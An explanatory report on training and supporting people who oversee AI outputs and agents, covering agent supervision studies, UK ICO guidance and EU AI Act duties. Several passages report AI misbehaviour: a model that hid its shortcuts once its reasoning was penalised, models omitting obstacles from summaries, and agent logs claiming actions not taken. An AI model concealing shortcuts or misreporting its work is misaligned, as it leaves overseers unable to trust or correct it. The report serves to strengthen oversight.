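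Habituation can also improve accuracy if people gradually learn when the AI is reliable. To test whether it helps or harms accuracy, Wang and Baiocchi suggest giving some staff the AI throughout, giving others no AI, and having the rest start or stop using it on randomly chosen dates. Trials that show or hide the AI's output case by case can mislead, because the same people decide both sets of cases. If the handlers in the example lost skill as fast as full-time users, such a trial would compare 83% with 76% and show a gain of 7 points instead of 3.

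There is some direct evidence of skill loss from an MIT study, summarised in AInauten's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds*. For four weeks, 67 people judged whether news-style headlines and images were real or manipulated. They were 21% more likely to be right with an AI assistant, but by the fourth week their performance on new images without it had dropped by 15.3%. People who have practised a profession for twenty years may keep their skills better. The concern for trainees is that they may never acquire those skills, though *Large language models in emergency medicine education* bases its warnings about this partly on opinion pieces and surveys.

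An obvious precaution is to have reviewers decide some cases without the AI, which would keep them in practice and let the employer find out how accurate they are on their own. Refresher training also seems sensible, but these experiments don't show how often staff need it. Clerc and colleagues tested pupils after two days, and Mozannar and colleagues tested people straight after the lessons. Child protection screeners in Allegheny County were still relying on brief training from years earlier.

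Staff need new training when the AI changes. Mozannar and colleagues point out that a person's understanding of when to trust the AI has to change whenever the AI does, although they tested only a fixed system. In the example with cars and vans, suppose an update lowers the AI's accuracy on private cars from 95% to 88% but raises it on vans from 60% to 90%. The AI alone is now right 89% of the time, up from 77.5%. Handlers who still follow the old rules will use its answer on cars and ignore it on vans, so they will be right on 168 of the 200 claims, or 84%, down from 87.5% before the update. Their decisions will stay worse until someone tells them that the rule about vans no longer applies.

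## AI agents: explaining actions to the people who supervise them

An AI agent takes many steps, some of which spend money, send messages or delete files. Its supervisor has to work out what it has done, what it is about to do and whether to stop it, whereas a reviewer of a risk score has only one output to judge.

The record of one task can run to hundreds of entries, with a mistake in just one of them. There is also no obvious moment for a person to step in, so someone has to decide where the agent should pause. If it pauses at every step, the supervisor might as well do the task themselves. If it pauses only at the end, an early mistake may have spoiled everything after it, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

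Much of the research on supervising agents concerns programmers. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it live and reviewed the results afterwards. Each of these tasks needs a different display.

### Six views of one refund

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to process refunds. A customer bought four lamps with a list price of £30 each, used a 20% discount code and paid £96. Two lamps arrived broken, so the customer is owed £48. The agent uses the list price from the product page and refunds £60.

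| Display | What the supervisor sees | Does it expose the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan in advance | Find the order, check the refund policy, refund two lamps, email the customer | No, because the agent hasn't calculated the amount yet |
| Permission request | "Refund £60 to the customer's card?" | Only if the supervisor knows what the customer paid |
| Running log | 23 entries, including "opened product page" and "issued refund of £60" | Yes, if the supervisor notices that the agent never opened the payment record |
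| Written reasoning | "Two lamps at £30 each were damaged, so the refund is £60" | Yes, if the supervisor knows about the discount |
| Summary at the end | "I refunded the customer for two broken lamps and confirmed by email" | No |
| Before and after | Before: paid £96, refunded £0. After: paid £96, refunded £60 | Yes, because half of £96 is £48 |

The before-and-after comparison is the easiest to check, but it appears only after the refund has been made. The shop could put the same information in the permission request: "Refund £60? The customer paid £48 for these items." The supervisor could then catch the mistake in a few seconds, before the refund is made.

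### Editing plans and approving steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people supervise an agent better when they can change its plan or its individual steps. The 248 online participants used an agent built on GPT-3.5 for six simulated errands, such as booking flights and paying off a credit card. Some could edit the plan before the agent started, some could approve or correct each step, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The table gives the share of correct results for three errands and for all six.

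| Errand | Agent's plan | Neither | Approve steps | Edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Change an alarm | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent left one out. People could fix this by editing the plan, but few managed to. The alarm plan was already correct, and some people's edits made it worse. For the trip, the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people could correct this only while the agent was running. Across all six tasks, neither editing the plan nor intervening while the agent ran clearly improved the results, and both made the work more demanding.

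People were also poor judges of the plans. Three of the six were flawed, and among participants who couldn't edit them, between 79% and 97% trusted each one. He et al. think this was because the plans were well organised and covered most of what the task required.

A good plan doesn't guarantee a good result either. Even with a perfect plan to follow, the agent got 235 of 717 cases wrong. Today's agents are much more capable than GPT-3.5 and should make fewer of these mistakes. But a supervisor who approves the plan for the lamp refund still can't see the amount, because the agent hasn't calculated it yet.

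### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests.

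That rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because a supervisor who refuses the dangerous requests has the same rate as one who refuses an equal number at random. The agreement fraction for other AI outputs shares this limitation.

Planted errors can show whether reviewers check an agent's requests before approving them. Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

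This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate. But the testers had no code of their own to lose in the test environment, so people at work may be more careful. Anthropic also published the figures to support an automated check that it sells as part of the product. The check blocked 89% of the same commands, but the article gives no figure for how often the check or the testers refused safe ones.

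Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them. Anthropic presents this as a sign that they examine plans more closely, which may be true, but users can also reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. Still, 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so for unexpected requests. Employers could therefore have agents ask less often about routine steps and mark the unusual ones. Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing whether an action can be undone, and how.

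They also point out that a refusal can be ambiguous. If the supervisor refuses the £60 refund, the agent may offer £60 in store credit, which repeats the mistake. The supervisor needs a way to reject the amount as well as the payment.

Letting people set rules in advance may reduce the number of requests. Yan (2026) tested this approach in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, another had an automated reviewer, and the third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

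The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the published figures imply that people with rules blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with about 60% for people asked to approve every action. The people with rules had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and they usually said yes when asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. Perhaps they assumed that their rules had already dealt with the risky actions, but Yan compared whole designs and so can't isolate the cause.

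### Checking the record afterwards

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people check an agent's finished work. They used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that lists its steps with text and screenshots, and ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. For six participants, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of them noticed.

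The second study compared ways of summarising the record. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record. People found errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271, but overall accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77%. The published figures imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. They were more confident in those 11 with the checklist, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The green ticks beside requirements may have reassured them, although a tick meant only that the agent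 had reported meeting the requirement and could be wrong.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic tests didn't catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of the 71 faults. In 79% of the cases where they missed a fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

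In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking of the code beyond the required tests. In 23 cases the checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases people tested for a risk specific to the task, and 26 of those ended with the fault fixed. Five people had evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it.

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero. For the lamps, the equivalent check is to compare the refund with what the customer paid.

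Skill in the work being supervised seems to matter more than experience with agents. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and the six beginners fixed 17%, though both groups were small. Experience with agents made no clear difference. A good supervisor for the refund agent may therefore be someone who has handled a lot of refunds.

### Can the supervisor believe the agent's account?

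A supervisor should know which parts of a log come from the model and which come from other software. A £60 refund recorded by the payment system is good evidence that £60 left the account, but the model's statement that it "checked the order and issued the correct refund" may be wrong. In the Magentic-UI studies, one participant added two side dishes to a pizza order. The log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63% of practitioners said they sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed.

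The written reasoning is harder to judge. Many agents explain their reasoning as they work, which can expose a misunderstanding, such as the £30 price, but the explanation may leave out something that affected the result. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would probably have thought the model had improved more than it had. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

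Summaries can also leave out problems. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that in two tests its new models failed more often than an earlier model to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. In the refund case, the customer's photograph of the broken lamps might fail to open. If the agent pays anyway and its summary doesn't mention the photograph, the supervisor will assume that the agent looked at it.

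A shortcut or obstacle that an agent reports is worth acting on, but a report that mentions neither is weak evidence that all went well. Displays could help by listing the evidence a task requires and leaving a blank where the agent didn't obtain it. One participant in the second Magentic-UI study preferred a checklist because it showed what the agent couldn't find. Researchers are also working on software that looks for such gaps. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether monitoring software can find important choices an agent didn't tell the user about, and point to the evidence for them.

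A supervisor can check a refund against the payment record without an accurate account of the agent's reasoning, much as people could check a drawn route through a maze. The agent's reasons matter more after a mistake, when the shop has to work out whether the agent made the same one on 200 other refunds.

### When software checks the agent first

People can't read every record, so employers increasingly use software to decide what reviewers see. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. The check allows or blocks actions, and the user has to approve actions again after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

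A second AI can also review an agent's finished work, and the agent's account of what it did may affect the reviewer's judgement. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against customers' reviews. Some recommendations came with an account of how the assistant had supposedly checked each requirement. The models caught nearly every error with or without the account, partly because they were always given the evidence. But elaborate accounts made three of the five reject more correct recommendations. The most affected model rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no account and 96% with the most elaborate one. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described reduced the 96% to 65%.

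Chen and colleagues found this in AI overseers and did not test people. The people in the Magentic-UI studies tended to make the opposite mistake, accepting wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. An AI overseer that rejects good work could still affect human supervisors by sending them more cases to review.

How much people have to review depends on more than the agent's accuracy. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that answered audit questions about patient records. Two of them were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time on their own. To reach 76% with human help, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. An employer who chose the slightly more accurate agent could therefore have about a third more cases to review.

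### What to teach supervisors

No controlled trial seems to have tested a course for people who supervise agents. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, who showed participants their results halfway through. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden faults before seeing their results and 51% afterwards. More of them recognised the fault, although they didn't check more often. This is encouraging, but every participant received feedback, so practice alone might explain the gain. One participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions", and such suspicion can also lead people to doubt correct work.

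The benefit of seeing a failure may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obvious one, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is tentative. If it holds up, an annual course of dramatic failures won't keep supervisors alert for long, and they will need examples spread through their ordinary work.

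The following advice is untested as training, but it addresses mistakes that people made in these studies:

- Decide what would be the most damaging mistake in this task, and check for that one.
- Compare amounts, names and dates with a record that the agent didn't write.
- Look for what is missing, such as a file the agent didn't open or a price it had to guess.
- Spend the most time on actions that can't be undone, and know how to stop the agent before they happen.
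- Don't accept a result because the plan was tidy or the steps looked sensible.

A trainer could turn the lamp refund into an exercise by showing the six displays one at a time and asking each supervisor when they would step in. The exercise should also include plenty of correct refunds, to show whether supervisors have just become more suspicious.

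## UK guidance: what reviewers should be taught, and what employers do

The main UK advice on training reviewers is in *Explaining decisions made with AI*, by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute. They published a draft in December 2019 and the final version in 2020. The advice is good practice, not a statutory code, so employers could treat the training as optional. Doing so became riskier in February 2026, when a legal test that depends on whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision came into force. The ICO considers training part of meaningful involvement.

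### Turning statistics into reasons

The guidance is mainly about explaining decisions to the people they affect, but someone inside the organisation must first understand the AI's output. The ICO calls this person the "implementer", a term that includes reviewers.

The ICO's *Task 4* divides the implementer's work into three steps. The first is to identify which inputs mattered most in a case and how they interacted, and to compare that with how the model behaves in general. Employers can present this information in words, graphics, tables or a mixture. The second is to check whether each correlation makes sense for the person concerned. The third is to take the relevant correlations into account in the decision and explain the decision in plain language.

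In one of the ICO's examples, a model rejects a job candidate because long periods of unemployment are correlated with poor performance at work. The candidate spent those years caring for family full-time, so the reviewer has to consider whether the correlation applies to them. Checking can also lead a reviewer to give a factor more weight. If a model predicts lung cancer partly from family history, a doctor who knows that the patient doesn't smoke may conclude that family history matters a great deal in this case.

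The ICO admits that no simple technical tool can do the second step, so reviewers could drop whichever correlations they dislike, as the child protection screeners could when they blamed high scores on repeated reports. The explanation may also fail to match the decision. If the recruiter decides that the career gap is irrelevant and leaves it out of the reasons, but still ranks the candidate by the original score, the gap has affected the result without appearing in the explanation. A reviewer who rejects a factor also has to stop relying on the part of the score that came from it.

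### The training list

The ICO's *Task 5* sets out what implementers should learn:

- **How machine learning works.** Staff need a basic grasp of its statistical character, and trainers should avoid describing AI systems as if they were human.
- **Uncertainty and error measures.** Staff should understand confidence intervals and error bars, and know that different measures of error can conflict.
- **Over-trust and distrust.** Training should cover automation bias and its opposite, along with common mistakes in weighing statistics, such as assuming that every cluster of data points means something.
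- **Applying a population pattern to one person.** A model's output describes people with similar data, so staff should weigh it against the individual's circumstances.

The list is broad, and a trainer would have to turn it into exercises. The following half-day course, an invented example, is for benefit caseworkers whose tool flags claims that may involve undeclared earnings.

| Start | Subject | What caseworkers do |
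|---|---|---|
| 9.00 | How the tool works | Go through its inputs, the past claims it learned from, and the records it can't read, such as letters and phone notes |
| 9.30 | Uncertainty and errors | Work out how often flags are right at two different thresholds |
| 10.15 | Over-trust and distrust | Decide 12 flagged past claims, first without seeing the tool's reasons and then with them, and learn the truth after each one |
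| 11.15 | Break | |
| 11.30 | One claimant | Decide what evidence would confirm or rule out the tool's concern |
| 12.15 | Explaining the decision | Write a short explanation for the claimant and fill in the override log |

For the 9.30 session, the trainer could use test results from 1,000 claims, 50 of which involved undeclared earnings.

| Threshold | Claims flagged | Flags that were right | Undeclared earnings found | All claims sorted correctly |
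|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 40 (40%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 93% |
| Low | 240 | 48 (20%) | 48 of 50 (96%) | 81% |

The lower threshold finds eight more cases of undeclared earnings but also flags 132 more honest claimants. This comparison can show caseworkers why a tool that "finds 96% of cases" may be wrong about four of every five people it flags.

If the office uses the high threshold, about five of the 12 practice flags should be right. Caseworkers then see errors about as often as they will at work, so the exercise is less likely to make them too trusting or too suspicious.

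In the 11.30 session, the tool has flagged a woman because of irregular deposits in her bank account. She explains that her brother is repaying a loan. The 40% figure describes everyone the tool flags, so it doesn't show whether she has undeclared earnings, and the caseworker's impression that she seems honest doesn't either. It is more useful to ask for messages about the loan or the record of the original payment, and check whether the amounts match.

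### Why training has legal weight

The UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, has special rules for significant decisions that are solely automated. A significant decision has a legal effect, such as refusing a benefit, or a similarly serious one, such as rejecting a job application. The law used to prohibit these decisions, with three exceptions. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been able to make them much more freely if they provide safeguards. People must be able to get information about the decision, comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

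The law now states that a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. In draft guidance published on 31 March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator gives five criteria for meaningful involvement ("ADM" is automated decision-making). The person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
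- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training and qualifications needed to follow the system's "logic, outputs, limitations, and risks"; and
- consider the information that the decision rests on.

The ICO expects reviewers to meet these criteria every time they make a decision about someone. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions still have no meaningful human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement either. The review also has to happen before the decision takes effect, and the employer should record how the reviewer was involved.

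A benefits office whose caseworkers approve AI outputs they don't understand may therefore be making solely automated decisions without realising it, and may owe claimants safeguards it hasn't provided. Claims involving health data carry a further risk, because the law still restricts solely automated decisions based on such sensitive data.

The timing of human review is a particular problem with AI agents. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* reports that the ICO expects organisations to know an advertising agent's objectives, what it may do and when a person can step in, not just to check its results afterwards.

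Once a person meaningfully reviews a decision, claimants lose the specific safeguards for solely automated decisions, even if the AI heavily influenced the result, as Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*. Huq argues that a different legal duty should help to fill the gap. In a 1970s case about schools in Tameside, the House of Lords held that a minister had to take reasonable steps to find out what he needed to know before overruling the council. Huq argues that officials who rely on AI should likewise inquire into the system's suitability and reliability, as well as the facts of the case.

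Courts give public authorities a lot of freedom to decide what inquiries to make, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries were enough. If courts accepted Huq's argument, though, an authority would find it hard to defend relying heavily on a tool without knowing how often it was wrong.

The ICO does not seem to have published its final guidance by early December 2026, so the five criteria could still change. Its consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026), and its *Technology* page later gave "Winter 2026" as the publication date. *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), dated 13 November, still described the guidance as "forthcoming". The ICO must also produce a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account, but Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that it isn't expected to take effect until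 2027.

### What recruiters were doing

Many employers seem to believe that their staff are making decisions when, by the ICO's test, the software is making them. This is the main finding of the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, a 2026 report on more than 30 employers that use automated recruitment tools.

According to the report's *Introduction*, the ICO looked for employers by searching the web and the customer case studies on tool providers' sites, then checked employers' privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions. During 2025 it contacted 37 employers, meeting 16 by video and corresponding with the other 21. Some employers demonstrated their tools, and the ICO also received documents such as risk assessments. Most employers thought the rules on solely automated decisions probably didn't apply to them. The ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 were likely to be making such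 decisions, and all 16 agreed to act on its recommendations.

These figures can't be used to estimate how common the problem is among UK employers, because the ICO chose to approach organisations that looked likely to have it. Taking part was voluntary, and the work was not an audit or investigation. The ICO says in its *Key findings* that it did not name employers or tools, describe actual harm to candidates or study outcomes. The report therefore contains no evidence on whether the tools rejected good candidates, or whether closer review would have prevented those rejections.

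Employers usually argued that people were involved because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to read the answers of low-scoring candidates. In one case study from the report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager can see each candidate's answers and an overall rating of red, amber or green. The manager's training covered the need to review every score, but they concentrate on the green candidates, may look at some amber ones, and only glance at the red ones before rejecting them.

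Suppose 200 people apply to this employer. The numbers below are invented, and the last column applies the ICO's reasoning to them.

| Rating | Candidates | Manager's time on each | Meaningful involvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 40 | 5 minutes | Yes |
| Amber, read | 30 | 5 minutes | Yes |
| Amber, rejected unread | 30 | None | No |
| Red | 100 | 5 seconds | No |

The manager has clicked "reject" for all the red candidates, but the tool has in effect made the decision. The manager may notice that a green candidate is unsuitable, but will hardly ever discover that a red one is good. In terms of the review formula, the manager corrects almost none of the tool's wrong rejections. The employer is unlikely to learn about these mistakes later, since the rejected candidates work somewhere else.

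The manager's training was correct but incomplete. Following it would take nearly 17 hours at five minutes per candidate, while the manager's actual process takes about six. The ICO says this tension between efficiency and real review is most noticeable when employers reject people. It gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. At five minutes each, one person would need about 22 working weeks to read them all.

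The employer has two lawful options. It can give every candidate a proper review, or let the tool reject people and provide the safeguards. In the example with 200 applicants, if ten of the 130 candidates rejected without a proper review asked for a human decision, and each took 20 minutes, that would add less than three and a half hours. The safeguards would therefore probably take less staff time than reviewing everyone properly. But they would help only candidates who complained, and a candidate wrongly rated red may not know the rating was wrong.

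Employers can also reduce the number of applications to review by asking yes/no questions about essential requirements, such as the right to work in the UK. In *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, the ICO doesn't count a rejection based on these questions as automated decision-making, because the software only applies a rule that a person has already set. It does count an automatic rejection for falling below a minimum "fit" score, because the tool has evaluated the candidate.

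Surveys of employers may not detect inadequate human involvement. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. It also cites a survey in which only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making. The ICO infers that true use is low because many systems keep some human involvement. But most of the recruiters also thought their staff were sufficiently involved, so the real figure could be well above 1%.

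### How good is the advice?

The ICO cites no experiments in its training list, and the evidence for the items on it is uneven. In the training experiments, general lessons on how AI works did little without practice, and warnings to be sceptical tended to backfire. That makes the ICO's advice to cover distrust as well as over-trust sensible, but nobody seems to have tested whether teaching both together works.

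Confidence scores can help reviewers choose which cases to read closely. This gives some support for teaching reviewers about uncertainty, but not for teaching them about error bars. Staff at the child protection hotlines considered the individual, as the guidance advises, but they already had that habit, so their experience doesn't show that a course can teach it.

The list omits the most promising kind of training, which is practice on a particular system's right and wrong outputs with immediate feedback. The ICO asks for example-based demonstrations of what AI does well, but for its limitations it mostly recommends a working knowledge of statistics. A course built that way could teach reviewers statistics without showing them examples of the system's mistakes. This is why the sample course includes 12 past claims with known answers.

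The list also doesn't cover how long a reviewer should have for each case, and time isn't among the five criteria in the draft guidance. The ICO's audit toolkit tells employers to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time, but doesn't suggest how much. An employer could find out by timing careful reviews of a few dozen ordinary cases. If caseworkers need 12 minutes per claim, a target of 50 claims a day would take ten hours, and training wouldn't make it achievable.

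The 2026 criteria include authority and discretion for reviewers, but they also omit the ICO's earlier points about penalties and incentives. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) records the regulator's view that reviewers need authority to override an output and confidence that they won't be penalised for it. In another early blog post, the ICO also asked employers to give staff suitable incentives and support.

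In its training list, the ICO recognises that people may go along with a system because they fear being held liable for disagreeing. Its remedy is "strong regimes of accountability", which could make the fear worse if only those who disagree are held accountable. For example, a caseworker who overrides a flag and pays a fraudulent claim is easy to identify afterwards, while one who leaves an honest claimant without money for six weeks by accepting a wrong flag can cite the flag as the reason.

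Employers could reduce this imbalance by asking staff for a short reason when they accept an output as well as when they reject one, at least on a sample of cases. These records would also help show whether reviewers had assessed the outputs. In 2019 the ICO identified reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they assessed its outputs as a warning sign. Managers should judge both kinds of decision by the evidence the caseworker had at the time, and keep the number of overrides out of performance targets.

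## EU rules: what overseers must be told and able to do

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for "high-risk" AI systems, and splits the duties between the company that makes a system and the organisation that uses it. In UK data protection law, by contrast, the amount of human involvement mainly determines which safeguards apply. The high-risk uses include credit scoring, exam marking and, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, sorting CVs. For most high-risk uses, the duties start on 2 December 2027.

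### Instructions, controls and people

If a bank buys software that ranks job applicants, the software company is the "provider" and the bank is the "deployer". Each has its own role in making oversight work.

| Who | Duty | What it could mean for CV ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Write instructions for use (Article 13) | State which jobs the company tested the software on, and which CVs it misreads |
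| Provider | Build in the means of oversight, or specify measures for the deployer (Article 14) | Let recruiters see what the software read, change the ranking and stop the process |
| Deployer | Assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) | Train recruiters on this software and let them overrule it |

The Act uses "operator" differently from how this report has used it so far. Its definition covers the businesses and bodies in the supply chain, including deployers, as the law firm Taylor Wessing points out. The term therefore applies to the bank but not to the recruiter who checks the ranking.

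According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured it, circumstances that could make it less accurate, the oversight measures and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. This is more than Duke's one-page "Model Facts" label covered, but the Act requires the instructions to be comprehensible to the deployer, which is an organisation. A recruiter may never see them, so the bank will have to turn them into something its staff can use.

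Article 13 doesn't clearly require a reason for each score either, because the provider has to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A provider could perhaps argue, as Duke's developers did, that good instructions and test results are enough. That argument would be harder to defend for CV ranking than for sepsis alerts, because the Act also gives people affected by some high-risk decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer, such as the bank.

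Some providers may not know enough to write good instructions. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on recruitment software that relies on another company's language model. The software's seller is responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, but it may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the language model's developer, in which case the bank will lack that information too.

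The European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions, but leaves them free to organise their own resources for doing so. It sets no number of training hours and no test of competence. If the instructions require recruiters to read every CV before rejecting it, the bank can choose who reads them, but it would probably break the rules if it gave its recruiters too little time.

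### Five abilities, applied to CV ranking

The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Suppose 400 people apply for a job at the bank. The software scores each CV from 0 to 100, and a recruiter reads the top 40.

The recruiter must first be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies. To help with understanding, the screen could show the facts the software extracted beside the original CV, and training could include CVs that it misread. To monitor the system, the recruiter also needs counts that cover all the applicants. Suppose 40 of the 400 applicants used a two-column layout. If layout made no difference, about four of them should reach the top 40, and the chance that none would is only about 1%. A recruiter who saw from the counts that none had could suspect that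 the software can't read two-column CVs, but couldn't discover the problem from the 40 CVs on the screen alone.

The second ability is to stay aware of automation bias. In the training experiments, warnings and general lessons tended to make people doubt right answers as well as wrong ones, so an on-screen warning from the provider might do the same. It is more useful to teach recruiters that over-relying on a ranking mostly means leaving low-ranked CVs unopened. The bank could mix 20 randomly chosen CVs from the other 360 into the recruiter's pile, without showing their scores. If 5% of the low-ranked applicants deserved an interview, the sample would contain one of them on average, and none about a third of the time. The bank would therefore need to combine results from many vacancies before drawing conclusions.

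Third, the recruiter must be able to interpret the output correctly, which means knowing what a score measures. Punzi and colleagues describe systems that turn the CV and the job description into lists of numbers and calculate how similar the lists are. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of their products item by item, and |a| and |b| are their lengths as vectors. In a very simple version, the lists count words. If the advert mentions customers three times and lending four times, its list is (3, 4). An applicant who copies that wording twice has the list (6, 8) and scores 1.00. Another applicant who mentions customers three times but writes "mortgages" instead of "lending" has the list (3, 0) and scores 9 / (5 × 3), or 0.60.

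Newer systems can recognise that a mortgage is a kind of loan, but the score still measures how closely the CV resembles the advert. A score of 82 doesn't mean an 82% chance of doing the job well. Training should cover this, and the screen could link each requirement in the advert to the passage in the CV that seems to meet it, so the recruiter can see that "ten years in mortgages" is lending experience. Some systems instead use a language model to produce the score, and the reasons it writes may not match how it reached that score.

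The fourth ability is to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A button that moves a candidate up the list is the easy part. Recruiters also need instructions on when to use it, such as:

> Correct the ranking if the software misread the CV, missed an equivalent qualification or marked someone down for something the job doesn't need. You don't need your manager's approval. If the job is unlike the ones in the test results, ignore the ranking and read the CVs in the order they arrived.

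Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system or stop it in a safe state, for example with a stop button. Software that ranks applicants may also send rejection emails overnight. In a safe state, every application would stay open and no emails would go out. Staff should practise the stop procedure, and someone who can carry it out should be on duty whenever the software can send messages.

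The law is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum work. For CV ranking, Article 14 doesn't set a number of checkers or a minimum share of errors they must catch.

### What applies now, and what comes later

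The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they generally apply from 2 August 2028.

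Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), Annex III systems on the market before December 2027 have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model. If the software company sells its first copy in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design, a bank could apparently buy another copy in 2029 without taking on these duties. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody modifies them.

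Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies and covers every AI system used at work. It originally obliged providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have had to "take measures to support" its development, considering people's knowledge and the setting, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The legislators said they made the change because the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened small firms in particular. The more specific duty to train overseers of high-risk systems remains, as Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, points out.

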